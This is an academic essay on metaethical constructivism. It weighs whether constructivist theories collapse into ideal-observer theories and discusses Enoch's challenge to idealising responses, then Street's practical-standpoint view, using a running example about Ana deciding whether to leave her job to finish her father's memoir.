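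### Constructivism all the way down

In *A Problem for Ambitious Metanormative Constructivism*, Hussain (2012) asks what constructivism must be like to count as a new kind of metaethical theory. He calls constructivists who want it to be one "ambitious". He sets aside theories like Rawls's and Scanlon's, at least on readings where they describe the deliberators in normative terms without explaining how to understand those terms.

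Hussain begins with a relation that he calls CONSTRUCTS. It holds between a claim P and the fact that certain subjects, following a certain procedure in certain conditions, produce an outcome that corresponds to P. The outcome can be a belief, but it can also be a desire, an act or a piece of behaviour. He avoids saying that the procedure constructs "the fact that P", in case talk of facts favours realism. He does insist on a constructivist answer to the Euthyphro question, so P has to be the case because of the outcome and not the other way round. Since the procedure is usually hypothetical, he then gives a more definite version, which is roughly this:

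> There is nothing more to its being the case that P than that certain subjects would produce the outcome corresponding to P if they followed a certain procedure in certain conditions.

The phrase "nothing more to" raises a question about what a fact consists in. Hussain compares this question to a disagreement about tables. Two people can be equally sure that there is a table in front of them and still disagree about whether its being a table is only a matter of how some atoms are arranged or also of how people treat it.

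The kind of theory this is depends on the words after "than that". If they are all non-normative, the theory is presumably a naturalistic reduction. Hussain thinks that such theories probably deserve to be called constructivist, and that Railton's and Smith's might be among them, but they aren't new. A constructivist could instead use only norms of theoretical reason, which are norms for belief. What we should do would then depend entirely on those norms, and we would still need an account of them. Hussain suspects that few people think this kind of reduction is possible.

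That leaves descriptions that use normative terms of practical reason, such as "reasonable" when it applies to choices. It looks as if the constructivist now has to choose between realism, expressivism and the other familiar accounts of what these terms mean. But an ambitious constructivist has another answer, because the formula is supposed to apply to every practical normative claim, including claims about what reasonable deliberators would do. In Ana's case, this gives a series:

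- Ana should leave her job.
- Reasonable deliberators would endorse the claim that Ana should leave her job.
- Reasonable deliberators would endorse the claim that reasonable deliberators would endorse the claim that Ana should leave her job.

The second claim contains the word "reasonable", so it is also normative, and it amounts to nothing more than the third. The third leads to a fourth, and so on for ever. Hussain calls this "constructivism all the way down". Whenever someone asks for a realist or expressivist account of a claim in the series, the constructivist points to the next claim.

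Hussain thinks it takes some work to show that this is hopelessly circular. The constructivist uses the series only to explain what sort of fact it is that Ana should leave, not to teach the word "reasonable" to someone who doesn't understand it. Ana can know that she should leave without going through the series, by thinking about her father and the book as she did before.

### Bishop Stubbs

Hussain's own objection comes from a dispute about truth. According to the coherence theory, a proposition is true if it fits with a system of other propositions. Bertrand Russell replied that the false proposition "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder" would also fit into a suitable system, since one could invent a coherent set of falsehoods that includes it.

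Ralph Walker gives the natural answer to Russell, which is that a true proposition has to fit with what people actually believe, and nobody believes the novel. But Walker thinks this answer fails if every truth consists in coherence. The truth about what people believe would then also consist in coherence, so we could add "people believe that Bishop Stubbs was hanged" to the novel. We can rule the novel out only if some fact about what people believe doesn't itself consist in coherence.

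Ambitious constructivists don't have to accept a coherence theory of truth, but Hussain thinks they have a similar problem. A second series starts with "It is not the case that Ana should leave her job" and continues with "Reasonable deliberators would endorse the claim that it is not the case that Ana should leave her job". The two series can't both be right, so constructivists need to explain what makes one right and the other wrong. Saying that the deliberators would in fact endorse one claim and not the other doesn't seem to help, because on this theory there is nothing more to their endorsing a claim than the next claim in the series, and both series have a next claim.

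Ordinary facts about Ana's situation don't obviously help. Hussain allows the constructivist to include them in the description of the procedure, so the deliberators can know how much the book matters to her and what her employer would lose. But they know these facts in both series. The important claim is about what reasonable people would conclude from them. That claim is normative, so it belongs to the series too.

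Someone might reply that we can build a similar series with truth. If Ana should leave, then it is true that she should, and it is true that this is true, and so on. We can do the same for the claim that she shouldn't. Nobody concludes from this that there is no fact about whether she should leave. Hussain answers that "it is true that Ana should leave" isn't meant to explain what the fact that she should leave consists in. Something else settles that, and the rest of the series follows. In the constructivist's series, each claim is supposed to be explained by the next, so there is nothing outside the series to settle it.

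He also distinguishes his objection from the charge of relativism, which would be that Ana should leave according to some people and not others. If he is right, either both claims hold for everyone or neither does.

Firth avoids this problem because whether his observer would approve of Ana's leaving is a question about the psychology of an imagined being, so the explanation stops after one step. The ambitious constructivist keeps normative terms in the description of the deliberators to avoid a reduction like Firth's, and so has nothing outside the series to settle which answer is right. This is the best reason to think that a thoroughgoing constructivism can't be both informative and independent of the familiar theories. Hussain is more cautious. He admits that he hasn't ruled out a reply, and leaves it to constructivists to find one.

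### Southwood on cricket

Darwall, Gibbard and Railton raise a further objection, which Street endorses. Suppose one constructivist says the true normative claims are those that emerge from procedure A, while another prefers procedure B. This looks like an ordinary disagreement about what we ought to do, and people with any metaethical view could take either side. If so, the claim that a procedure determines normative truth isn't a metaethical claim, and the first premise of the collapse argument compares a moral theory with a metaethical one.

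Southwood thinks this is a mistake. In cricket, a batsman who is out has to leave the field, and fielders who think he is out appeal to the umpire. Suppose one person says that a batsman is out if the umpire gives him out, and another says that he is out if the bowler's appeal is louder than 100 decibels. They could well be disagreeing about what being out *is*. Similarly, one philosopher might say that reasons come from a procedure that involves only finding the best means to our ends, and another that the procedure also involves scrutinising those ends. They could be disagreeing about which reasons we have, but they could equally be disagreeing about what it is to have a reason.

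He is right that an account of a procedure can be an account of the nature of a fact. But his example doesn't separate constructivism from ideal-observer theories. When Firth and Brandt disagreed about whether the observer has to be omniscient, they too were disagreeing about the nature of moral facts or the standard for judging them. If anything, the example strengthens the collapse argument, since it supports the first premise.

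Cricket is also a case where reduction seems harmless. We can measure decibels and describe an umpire raising a finger without using normative terms. Hussain likewise suggests that most of us are constructivists about the laws of cricket, which members of the Marylebone Cricket Club decide by vote. He leaves open, though, whether we can describe a vote in wholly non-normative terms. People invented cricket and can change its laws by agreement, but it is much less clear that they could make exploitation right by following some procedure.

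Even in cricket, the procedure may not fully determine who is out. Hussain mentions that a batsman who is out under the laws can leave without waiting for the umpire's decision. So in a sense he can be out before anyone has said so, and an umpire who misses a faint touch of the bat can get it wrong. Someone who wants the umpire's word to settle the matter could appeal to an ideal umpire who sees everything. But then it is natural to think that this umpire would give the batsman out because he *is* out, which is the realist's answer to the Euthyphro question.

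### Decisions and desires

Southwood's other reply does try to keep the theories apart. He offers it on behalf of people who define constructivism by procedures, although he defines it by the role of correct reasoning. He says that constructivist procedures are deliberative and end in a decision, a choice or an agreement, whereas ideal-observer procedures, such as Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy and Lewis's imaginative acquaintance, end in genuine or authentic desires.

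A decision commits a person in a way that a desire does not. Ana might want both to leave her job and to stay, and she settles what to do by deciding. Agreement also differs from approval, because it takes at least two people to agree, while one observer is enough for approval.

But both kinds of outcome fit the schema. If R can be approval or desire, it can also be a decision, so the argument's conclusion still follows. Suppose Firth's observer has to vote on whether to permit each act instead of merely feeling approval or disapproval. It has the same knowledge and impartiality, and it votes according to its feelings. On Southwood's test the theory now seems constructivist, but we have learned nothing new about what makes acts right.

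The agreement in Rawls's theory is also less social than it sounds, because the veil of ignorance removes whatever could lead the parties to disagree. Rawls says that we can look at their choice from the standpoint of one of them, selected at random. Smith's recent theory is another problem for the test. It is plainly an ideal-adviser theory, yet its ideal agent makes plans for the actual one, and a plan is closer to a decision than to a desire.

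Lenman suggests a different contrast, which concerns the conditions. He thinks a constructivist procedure must be one that human beings could in principle follow, or a test they could apply. This requirement excludes Firth's omniscient observer but not Hume's general point of view, so it separates constructivism from Firth's version of the ideal-observer theory but not from every theory that resembles it.

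The contrast between decisions and desires might still reflect a deeper difference between the theories. People make decisions for reasons, and we can ask whether they deliberated well. A desire can simply be the effect of vivid information, as Lonnie-Plus's wishes for Lonnie might be. If constructivists count a decision only when it results from good deliberation, the quality of the reasoning matters to them in a way it need not matter to Railton or Lewis.

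If the deliberators decide for good reasons, however, it seems that those reasons could provide the explanation without the deliberators. Blackburn asks us to suppose that it is reasonable to reject someone's principles because they lead to vast inequalities of wealth. He then asks why the inequality isn't what makes the principles wrong, and why we need a hypothetical agreement. Southwood answers that the inequality can be what makes them wrong, because Scanlon's formula about reasonable rejection is an account of what being wrong consists in, not of which features make principles wrong. This is a good answer for a theory of wrongness that can take reasons for granted. A thoroughgoing constructivist can't give it in the same form, because they must also explain the deliberators' reasons.

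So the dilemma applies to deliberation too. If deliberating well means only going through certain psychological steps, the resulting decision is a psychological event, just as a desire is, and the constructivist has made the same kind of reduction as Firth, but to a different psychological response. If it means deliberating as one should, the theory differs from Firth's, but the constructivist has to say where the standards of good deliberation come from.

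## Why responses should be idealised at all

Firth's observer, Lonnie-Plus and the parties in the original position are all deliberately unlike real people. Ideal-observer theorists and constructivists both set aside most of people's actual responses and count only those they would have under better conditions. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks what justifies this. His challenge applies to any theory on which idealised responses make normative claims true, so it doesn't favour either side in the dispute about collapse, though one side might have a better answer to it.

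### Checking the watch's batteries

Enoch thinks the natural reason for idealising anything is that a better instrument is more likely to give the right answer. For example, before you rely on a watch to tell the time, it makes sense to check that its batteries are charged.

This reason depends on the time being independent of the watch. Suppose instead that the time were whatever your watch showed. Then, as Enoch puts it, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading". You might still prefer a charged battery, but not because it would make the watch more accurate.

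For a realist, Ana's wants are a guide to what matters, as a watch is a guide to the time, and she can make them a better guide by learning more. Someone who thinks her responses determine what she has reason to do can't justify improving them by saying that they would then be a better guide to what matters.

An obvious reply is that idealising gives better verdicts. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that the marriage would be doomed. If getting what we actually want were always good for us, the marriage would be good for her. A theory based on what she would want if she knew the facts avoids this result. Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that such theories always give the right verdicts, but he thinks this isn't enough. We could in principle devise many theories that do so, and we need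 some further reason to accept one of them.

Enoch also suspects that idealisers have abandoned what attracted them to responses. Railton wants a person's good to be something that suits that person. Bernard Williams, who held that people's reasons depend on their own motivations, wanted reasons to be able to explain what people do. Enoch thinks these are concerns about actual people, so they support theories based on actual responses. Theorists start with actual responses, meet counterexamples like the doomed marriage, and switch to ideal responses to avoid them. Their original concerns gave them no reason to switch, so the change looks ad hoc.

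This claim about motivation is important because Enoch admits that if the reasons for tying value to responses were neutral between actual and ideal ones, idealisers could justify idealising simply by pointing to its better verdicts.

Lewis suggested another defence, that idealisation may only spell out how we already justify our judgements. When we aren't sure whether something is good, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust our reaction more when we have done so. Enoch answers that we do this because we believe, perhaps without realising it, that there are independent facts about value to detect. He imagines an atheist who proposes that an act is religiously required if and only if a prophet in ideal conditions would sense that it is. Believers may well trust prophets, but they do so because they think prophets can find out what God requires, so their practice doesn't support the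 atheist's theory.

Enoch makes an exception for revisionists, who admit that ordinary thought about value may be realist and offer something to replace it. This is a large exception because, as Sobel points out, Lewis, Brandt and Railton all presented their theories in this spirit.

### Wanting things as they really are

Sobel thinks idealisers can explain what a better-informed person gets right, which is an independent fact about what an option would be like. This fact isn't normative, so subjectivists, who base a person's good on that person's own attitudes, can accept it without becoming realists about value.

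His example is a test of which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, keep her equally hungry for each one and vary the order, in case her toothpaste spoils the first. They can take these precautions without knowing which flavour she will prefer, and without believing that one flavour is best regardless of what she likes. The precautions give her a more accurate idea of each flavour, and her liking determines which is her favourite.

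Suppose Ana wants a year at home with the memoir because she imagines peaceful mornings with her father's letters, but she would actually spend a lonely year checking dates. If she would lose interest on learning this, then in Sobel's view she wanted the year as she falsely imagined it, not as it would be. A desire formed with what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast" is more truly a desire for its object.

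This helps to explain the details of some theories. For example, Lewis requires vivid imagination but not knowledge of every truth, presumably because many truths make no difference to what it would be like to live with an option. It also makes the charge of rigging less plausible. Critics often complain that we can't know much about what a fully informed person would want, and someone who wanted to guarantee familiar verdicts would be unlikely to choose a standard that obscure.

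Sobel rejects Enoch's claim about motivation too. If someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream would love it, then it suits her as she is, even though she doesn't want any now. It would be very odd to refuse to ask the locals about restaurants for fear of acquiring alien desires. Williams wanted to allow that people can have reasons that don't move them, which is impossible if only actual motives count. These points seem right, and they suggest that the concerns behind response-dependence are at least neutral between actual and ideal responses. Enoch has said what follows if they are neutral.

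In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch repeats his complaint that response-dependence theorists rarely let all our actual responses count, and privilege some of them. Sobel's account leaves something to explain, because he admits that a misinformed desire for something is still a desire for it. Ana does want the year off, even if she pictures it wrongly. A well-informed desire may fit its object better, but it is a further claim that only such desires determine what is good for her. Sobel answers that it would be much stranger to prefer desires that fit their objects less well. This is a fair reply to the charge that idealisers choose arbitrarily, but a critic can still ask why subjectivists should choose among desires at all.

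Perfect forecasts are also hard to provide. In earlier work, Sobel himself argued that nobody could have an accurate impression of all the first kisses they might have had, because after several kisses a person can no longer experience one as someone who has never been kissed. He accepts that idealising loses this justification wherever such a forecast is impossible.

Sobel defends his answer for well-being and thinks it extends to reasons for action. Kauppinen, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, sees no prospect of extending it to moral or aesthetic value. Wanting things as they really are doesn't require impartiality. Ana, for example, could know exactly what her absence would be like for each of her patients and still care much more about her father's book.

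### Colour and the possibility of error

Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, defends an account on which a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if that person, when rational, is disposed to do it on the basis of that fact. He answers Enoch by comparing reasons to colours. The science of vision gives us some grounds for a response-dependent account of colour, even if we may think of colours as belonging to objects whether or not anyone can see them. For example, light of different wavelengths can produce the same experience of colour. People who accept such an account will still take a jumper to the window to see what colour it is, and they can explain this by saying that the way it looks in daylight determines its colour. If so, moving to better conditions can make sense even when the fact we are checking depends on our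 responses.

This argument is revisionist, but Jurjako also denies that Enoch is entitled to assume that ordinary thought is realist. He cites surveys in which people's answers about whether morality is objective don't clearly support realism. He thinks idealisation requires only a distinction between how things seem and how they are. Humour seems to allow this distinction, although what is funny depends on what amuses people. Someone who mishears a question put to a politician, and laughs at the answer as a result, can be wrong to think it was a good joke.

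In *Naturalism, Normativity, and Reasons*, Tanyi doubts that we could revise our idea of reasons as easily as our idea of colour. If we gave up the idea that reasons have their own authority, we might have abolished reasons instead of explaining them. Scientists can also specify normal viewing conditions fairly easily, whereas philosophers disagree about what it is to be rational. Tanyi adds that the surveys mostly concern morality, and that getting from the objectivity of morality to a realist theory of reasons takes several steps.

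Jurjako replies that his account doesn't abolish normativity, because he doesn't try to define rationality in wholly non-normative terms. He relies on a thin notion of rationality, close to choosing effective means to one's ends. He also says that researchers have found ways to elicit more reflective answers since the surveys were done. Even if people's intuitions turned out to be neutral, this would count against Enoch, who needs them to be realist.

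The analogy shows that a response-dependence theory can favour responses given in better conditions, but it doesn't justify much idealisation. We judge colours by how they look to ordinary people in ordinary daylight. We don't ask how they would look to someone who could see ultraviolet, even though that person would see more. The equivalent for reasons would be Ana's responses on a normal day, after a good night's sleep. By that standard, she could still be wrong when she is exhausted or drunk. The possibility of error therefore gives a response-dependence theorist a reason to discount some responses, but it doesn't explain why the ones that count should be those of someone with full information.

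### Solving practical problems

Kauppinen justifies idealising responses by pointing to the problems that arise when people act on their immediate reactions. Acting on whatever we happen to desire can lead to ill health, garish wallpaper or a broken marriage. People who react to everything from their own position end up in the endless disputes that Hume described. To avoid these outcomes, we learn to distrust some reactions and defer to others. For Kauppinen, a point of view is ideal if adopting it is the most reliable way to avoid the problem, whether or not it helps us detect anything independent of us.

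Different problems call for different points of view. A person who keeps failing to get what she wants for herself needs an informed adviser who can take account of her future desires. Someone whose tastes leave her bored can learn from an experienced and unprejudiced critic. Kauppinen suggests that people whose competing goals bring them into conflict need an informed, impartial and sympathetic spectator. In his view, moral evaluation serves to prevent such conflict reliably, and so helps people satisfy their desires, whatever they are. This gives him a reason for impartiality that Sobel doesn't have.

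He uses these points of view to defend a fitting-attitude theory of value, on which to be admirable is to be someone it is fitting to admire. If admiring a dictator would somehow save a hundred lives, there would be a very good reason to admire him, but he still wouldn't be admirable. According to Kauppinen, this is because admiring people involves being disposed to emulate them. An impartial spectator would be glad if someone admired the dictator, but wouldn't want that person to succeed in acting like the dictator, so the admiration isn't fitting. The theory also allows someone to be aesthetically but not morally admirable. For example, an ideal critic would endorse admiring a singer who dresses brilliantly but is mean to her assistants, while an impartial spectator would not.

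This is a better answer to Enoch than the analogy with colour, because it explains which improvements to make. But it depends on what moral evaluation is for, and Kauppinen accepts that people will disagree about the problems and how best to solve them. If moral evaluation were meant to protect vulnerable people, for instance, the ideal spectator might have to take their side. He also treats our wish to avoid trouble as a reason to adopt the point of view that avoids it, and a thoroughgoing constructivist would have to explain that reason too.

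Using this answer to defend Firth is complicated because Kauppinen's spectator feels approval and also takes certain considerations to *favour* acting on an attitude. Kauppinen thinks we can explain favouring in other terms, but he leaves the question open. If we can't, the theory's description of the response includes a normative notion, and the theory is no more reductive than a constructivism about "reasonable" deliberators.

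### Idealising differently, or not at all

Dale Dorsey argues that critics and defenders of idealisation have both overlooked how different the roles it can play in a subjectivist theory are. He thinks the core of subjectivism does require idealised attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

Information and coherence can play different roles in Ana's case. Giving her more information might change what she cares about. If she thinks of the memoir as a sacred duty on Sundays and a tiresome chore on Mondays, we might have to make her attitudes coherent to establish what she already cares about. A subjectivist could say that the theory needs a settled attitude of hers to base anything on, which would justify coherence but not full information. This distinction doesn't answer Enoch by itself, because the subjectivist still has to justify each role. Ana could also become coherent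 by giving up either attitude, and the demand for coherence doesn't determine which.

Eden Lin argues that subjectivists about welfare don't need to idealise. They can instead consider people's attitudes in the life in which they get the thing in question. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want any, but she would like it if she ate it, and that would be an ordinary reaction. Similarly, the woman in Sobel's example would be miserable once she was married. We can say that the marriage would be bad for her without asking what an improved version of her would have wanted beforehand.

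Enoch's challenge to idealisers doesn't arise for a theory that appeals only to actual attitudes. Such a theory works better for welfare than for other normative facts, but even there it can leave a choice unsettled. Suppose Ana would become devoted to the book if she left her job, and would forget about it if she stayed. Each life would satisfy the attitudes she had in it, and she might still wonder which to choose. In the moral case, people who exploit a minority may go on enjoying it, and their actual attitudes don't show that they are wrong.

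Jurjako discusses Regan Reitsma's defence of actual desires as a basis for reasons. In Williams's example, a man wants a gin and tonic and doesn't know that the glass in front of him contains petrol. Idealisers say that he has no reason to drink it because he wouldn't want to if he knew what it was. Reitsma explains this more simply by saying that the man wants gin and drinking petrol won't get him any. Reitsma also worries that idealising the man, by having him think hard about dishonest waiters, might make him too suspicious ever to want a drink in a bar again. It is hard to see why that should affect his reasons now.

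Jurjako replies that an ideal adviser can take the man's actual desires into account without sharing them. In Michael Smith's example, someone loses badly at squash and is so furious that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. His ideal self would walk over and shake hands, but would advise the actual loser to leave the court, because he might lose control if he went near his opponent. Jurjako also suspects Reitsma of idealising without realising it, on the grounds that what is advisable for someone is what a better-informed person would advise.

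Reitsma seems right about this last point. The glass contains petrol whether or not anyone knows it, so we can explain why drinking it won't satisfy the man's desire without mentioning an adviser. If people were mistaken only about the means to their ends, we wouldn't need idealised responses. We need them if we think people can also be mistaken about their ends, as Ana would be if she were wrong to care so much about the book. Enoch still wouldn't be satisfied with Reitsma's kind of theory. Donald Hubin's similar view counts only desires for things wanted for their own sake, and Sobel quotes Enoch as asking why some desires should count and not others.

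### What constructivists could add

Constructivists can use several of these answers, but none is exclusive to constructivism. Sobel's also works for Railton's adviser, and Kauppinen's is explicitly a defence of the ideal observer. Unless constructivists have another answer, Enoch's challenge gives us no reason to separate the two kinds of theory.

One proposal does seem to come naturally to them, because it begins with people deliberating. When Ana is deciding whether to leave her job, she checks her savings and asks a publisher how long the book will take. If she found out that she had confused two bank accounts, she would reconsider without needing to be persuaded. Williams generalised this, saying rational deliberators have "a general interest in being factually informed". On this proposal, the theorist who gives Ana better information is helping her do something she is already trying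 to do.

Derek Parfit, a realist, used the same fact about deliberation against subjectivists. He agreed that we ought to learn about the outcomes of important decisions before we make them, but he thought this made sense only if outcomes have features that give us reasons to want or prevent them, whatever we desire. Otherwise, he argued, we would have no reason to give better-informed desires a higher status. Tanyi suggests that Parfit may have had something like Enoch's challenge in mind.

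Jurjako replies that features of outcomes might matter because of how we would respond to them. The loneliness of Ana's year off could count against it because she would mind being lonely. She would then have a good reason to find out how lonely it would be, even if loneliness didn't matter independently of her. So wanting information doesn't commit deliberators to realism. The constructivist can defend consistency even more easily. Ana can't both leave her job and keep it, so she has to resolve the conflict between her plans if she wants to carry out either, whatever she thinks about the nature of value.

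The proposal justifies less idealisation than it may seem to, though. Ana wants to know enough to decide well, and at some point she will stop looking for more information. She may have no interest in astronomy, and she might rather not know what her father wrote about her in his private letters. Sobel rejects Williams's claim about a general interest in information as a justification for idealising. Even if the claim is true, that interest is only one of the things a person cares about, and others can outweigh it. Williams required only that the agent have no false beliefs, not that she have full information. That is much closer to what Ana wants than the knowledge of Firth's observer or Lonnie-Plus. A constructivist who wants to give her more information must show that she would accept it as an improvement, or find some other justification.

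Ideal-adviser theorists can also use this proposal, since Ana-Plus is meant to be an improved version of Ana. It is much less useful to Firth, because Ana's interest is in being informed herself, and that doesn't explain why an omniscient stranger's reactions should matter to her. So constructivists who start from an agent's own deliberation have a reason for idealising that Firth lacks, but they share it with Railton and Smith.

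Impartiality is more difficult. A judge who favours her brother fails at her job, so we can call impartiality an aim of her kind of deliberation. But Ana isn't a judge. She may be thinking about what to do with her own life, and she can care more about her father than about her patients without making a mistake by her own standards. If she asks what she could justify to the patients, she has to consider the matter from their side, but a person can deliberate without asking that question.

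Consistency does not require impartiality. If Ana thinks her own disappointment is a reason for her to act, it may seem inconsistent to deny that her patients' pain is one too. But she can consistently hold that everyone has special reason to care about their own projects and families, as long as she accepts that her patients may put their families ahead of her book. Consistency requires her to treat similar cases in the same way, but leaves open whether her father and a stranger are similar cases.

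Smith tries to close this gap by arguing that an ideal agent would care about everyone's agency. Jurjako sees his view as compatible with a constructivism inspired by Hume. He thinks that because we are social creatures, most of us will usually find it reasonable to follow shared moral norms, but he doesn't claim that every rational person would.

A restricted constructivist can justify idealisation more directly. Rawls asks what would be fair to citizens with conflicting ends, and that question gives him a reason to stop the parties from favouring themselves. The reason holds only if fairness matters, which a thoroughgoing constructivist can't take for granted. A thoroughgoing constructivist could instead use Kauppinen's practical reason, that we need an impartial point of view to live together, but an ideal-observer theorist can use it too.

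## What follows from an agent's values, in place of what an ideal agent would say

Street answers the charge of collapse by leaving the imagined deliberators out of constructivism. Instead of defining constructivism by procedures, she offers what she calls the "practical standpoint characterization". She does so partly to distinguish constructivism from the ideal-observer theory, according to *What is Constructivism in Metaethics? (Part 1)* (2010), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions that summarises her 2010 paper.

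On Street's definition, a normative claim is true when, and because, it follows from within the practical standpoint. She equates an agent's values with the agent's judgements about reasons. To find out whether Ana has a reason to leave her job, we take her judgements about what she has reason to do, add the non-normative facts, and ask whether it follows that she has one. We don't ask how anyone would respond to her leaving. Only Ana's judgements count, not the speaker's, so if her brother thinks memoirs are worthless, that doesn't affect what she has reason to do.

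Street adds that we must describe the standpoint formally, relying only on what is involved in valuing anything at all, without assuming that any particular thing is worth valuing. In one of her examples, a woman cares more about counting blades of grass than about anything else. This woman has a practical standpoint just as Ana does, and according to Street, that standpoint gives her a reason to buy a calculator. The original position isn't formal in this way, because Rawls built the freedom and equality of citizens into it.

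### Whether a runner is safe

In baseball, a runner is safe, roughly, if he gets to the base before the ball does. Street imagines Derek Jeter sliding into second base just ahead of the ball, and asks what makes it true that he is safe. A response-dependence theorist would say he is safe because a good umpire would call him safe. Street says his being safe follows from the rules of baseball and the facts about the play.

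Appealing to what follows from an agent's values is meant to avoid the dilemma of whether to describe the responders in normative terms. A standpoint, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, doesn't represent an agent, so there is nobody who could get things wrong. Street also thinks her answer is closer to what people mean. Fans who argue about whether Jeter was safe are arguing about Jeter and the ball, not the psychology of an imaginary umpire.

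In 2010 the pitcher Armando Galarraga was one out away from a perfect game, in which no opposing batter reaches base, when the umpire Jim Joyce called a runner safe at first. Commentators said that Joyce had got it wrong. Griffioen points out in *Why Jim Joyce Wasn't Wrong* that they were making the controversial assumption that whether a runner is safe doesn't depend on the umpire's ruling. If the rules give the umpire the last word, then whatever he calls follows from the rules and the facts.

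Street can accept this, because the rules would still be what made his ruling count. A standpoint can include a similar rule. If Ana thinks she should do whatever her wisest friend would advise, her reasons depend on her friend's response, but only because she values the advice. The approval of Firth's observer is supposed to matter whether or not anyone values it.

A more serious difficulty is that, unlike the rules of baseball, the rules by which one value leads to another haven't been written down. Street therefore has to explain what "follows" means without assuming any norms.

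### The ticket to Rome

Street's traveller, on whom Ana is modelled, thinks she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately. She knows she can only do it by plane, but she says she has no reason at all to buy a ticket. A thoroughgoing constructivist can't start by saying that she ought to be more consistent, because that would be a norm that nobody's values had constructed.

Street says instead that if the traveller has both thoughts at once, in full awareness, she isn't making a normative judgement. Street compares her to a "parent" who has no children, which is impossible because of what a parent is, not because a rule forbids it. In the same way, Street thinks that someone who sees no reason to take the only means to an end can't be judging that she has conclusive reason to pursue that end. The means-end rule is therefore a constitutive norm, one that people must largely follow to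 count as making such judgements.

Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, collects some of Street's other examples. Nobody can judge, in full awareness, that a fact both is and isn't a reason to do something. A person also can't think that only facts of one kind are reasons to do something while treating a fact of another kind as a reason to do it.

Street builds standpoints out of judgements because desires don't work like this. *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010), another post on the Philosophical Disquisitions blog, describes her example of a man who will die unless surgeons amputate his leg. He can want both to live and to keep the leg, but he can't judge that he has conclusive reason to go on living and no reason to have the operation.

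The means-end rule also applies to people who don't know what their ends require. Street holds that the traveller has a reason to fly by her own lights even if she has never realised that she needs to, because her judgement about Rome commits her to whatever getting there involves. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025) explains this with Street's example of two simple creatures, one that values only its survival and one that values only its death. If they come across a poisonous plant, the first has a reason to leave it alone and the second has a reason to eat it, even if neither knows that it is poisonous. Neither creature is right or wrong to value what it does, since it has no other values to test that value against.

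Ana's case works the same way. Her judgement about the memoir, together with the fact that finishing it requires leaving her job, entails that she has a reason to leave. This would be true even if neither she nor any improved version of her ever noticed it.

But suppose Ana considers the two thoughts together and still keeps both. On Street's account, she then no longer counts as judging that she has decisive reason to finish the book. Levy (2019), in *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, points out that such a person's supposed judgements construct no reasons. Ana had a reason to leave while she was muddled, and she has got rid of it by being knowingly inconsistent. Street could reply that Ana can't care about the book as much as she says she does. That may be true of many people who say such things, but it is odd that someone could escape the consequences of an aim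 by refusing to face them.

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace asks what gives rules of deliberation their authority. If Ana's values construct the means-end rule, it needn't apply to people with other values. If the rule is an unexplained normative truth, constructivism doesn't cover all normative truths. And if it isn't normative, it is hard to see why anyone should follow it. Schwartz and Velasco, in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, accept that the rule isn't normative and deny that this is a problem. They cite Lewis Carroll's story of a tortoise who won't draw a conclusion from premises he accepts until he has a further premise telling him to draw it. Once he has that premise he needs another, and he never reaches the conclusion. Similarly, if Ana stays in her job, the norm she breaks is that she ought to leave. She doesn't also need a norm telling her to take the means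 to her ends.

This is a good answer to the demand for an extra norm, but it leaves open which rules are constitutive. Greif takes Street's test to be whether a competent speaker would say that someone who broke the rule was still judging or valuing. He mentions Michael Bratman's observation that philosophers have formulated even the means-end rule in several ways, and that Street's own formulations differ slightly. If the concept of valuing alone settled the matter, we would expect more agreement.

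### Three judgements that conflict

Most people's values conflict in ways that the means-end rule can't resolve. Let's change Ana's case so that she could keep her job and still finish the book, but only by writing every evening and weekend. She makes three judgements, and the numbers represent how strongly she holds each of them:

- She should finish the memoir this year (5).
- She should keep her job (4).
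- She should keep her evenings and weekends free for her daughter (3).

She can act on any two of these but not on all three, although she hasn't noticed this yet. Dropping any one makes the other two consistent, but what she should do then depends on which one she drops.

| Judgement dropped | What the other two entail | Total strength kept |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the memoir (5) | Telling her publisher that the book will be late | 4 + 3 = 7 |
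| Keep the job (4) | Handing in her notice | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Keep evenings and weekends free (3) | Finding someone to look after her daughter | 5 + 4 = 9 |

Street suggests looking first for judgements that Ana already makes, perhaps implicitly, about how to trade these things off. If there are none, we can appeal to whichever judgement is more fundamental to her. If that fails, we may have to accept that she faces a real dilemma, though Philosophical Disquisitions reports that Street thinks many apparent dilemmas come from ignorance. Levy describes Street's example of a woman with a nut allergy who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili. She also judges that she has conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life, and the chili contains nuts. Her judgement about health takes priority because it is more deeply *hers*, in that it supports and is supported by a great many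 of her other judgements.

If Ana drops the weakest judgement, she should look for childcare. The same follows if she chooses the repair that keeps the judgements with the greatest total strength. Counting judgements doesn't help, since every repair keeps two of them. A more cautious rule would accept only what all three repairs have in common, but they share only the conclusion that she will have to disappoint her publisher, leave her job or find childcare, which she could work out from her timetable without valuing anything.

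The rules can also disagree. Suppose the book needs so much time that Ana would have to give up both her job and her free evenings. She keeps the book if she starts from her strongest judgement, but abandons it if she maximises total strength, because the other two have a combined strength of 7 and the book has only 5. Greif raises this problem with the example of a closeted lesbian whose sexuality matters more to her than any one of the values that conflict with it, but perhaps not more than all of them together. He asks what it would mean for the weaker values to be collectively stronger.

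Adding the numbers also assumes that strengths have definite sizes as well as an order. If Ana's judgements had strengths of 8, 4 and 3, their order would be the same, but the book would outweigh the other two combined. It is hard to see what in the concept of valuing could determine whether the right number for the book is 5 or 8.

Greif argues that even the rule of starting from the strongest judgement isn't constitutive of valuing. His example is Joe, who values his long-term health more than he enjoys smoking, but starts his reasoning from the enjoyment and concludes that he needn't live so long. Joe may be irrational, but he is clearly still valuing something. If the rule were constitutive, people who underestimated the importance of their own values would stop valuing, but Street wants to allow that people can make this mistake.

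Street accepts that if a person's reasons depended on an arbitrary order of consideration, there would be no fact about what they were.

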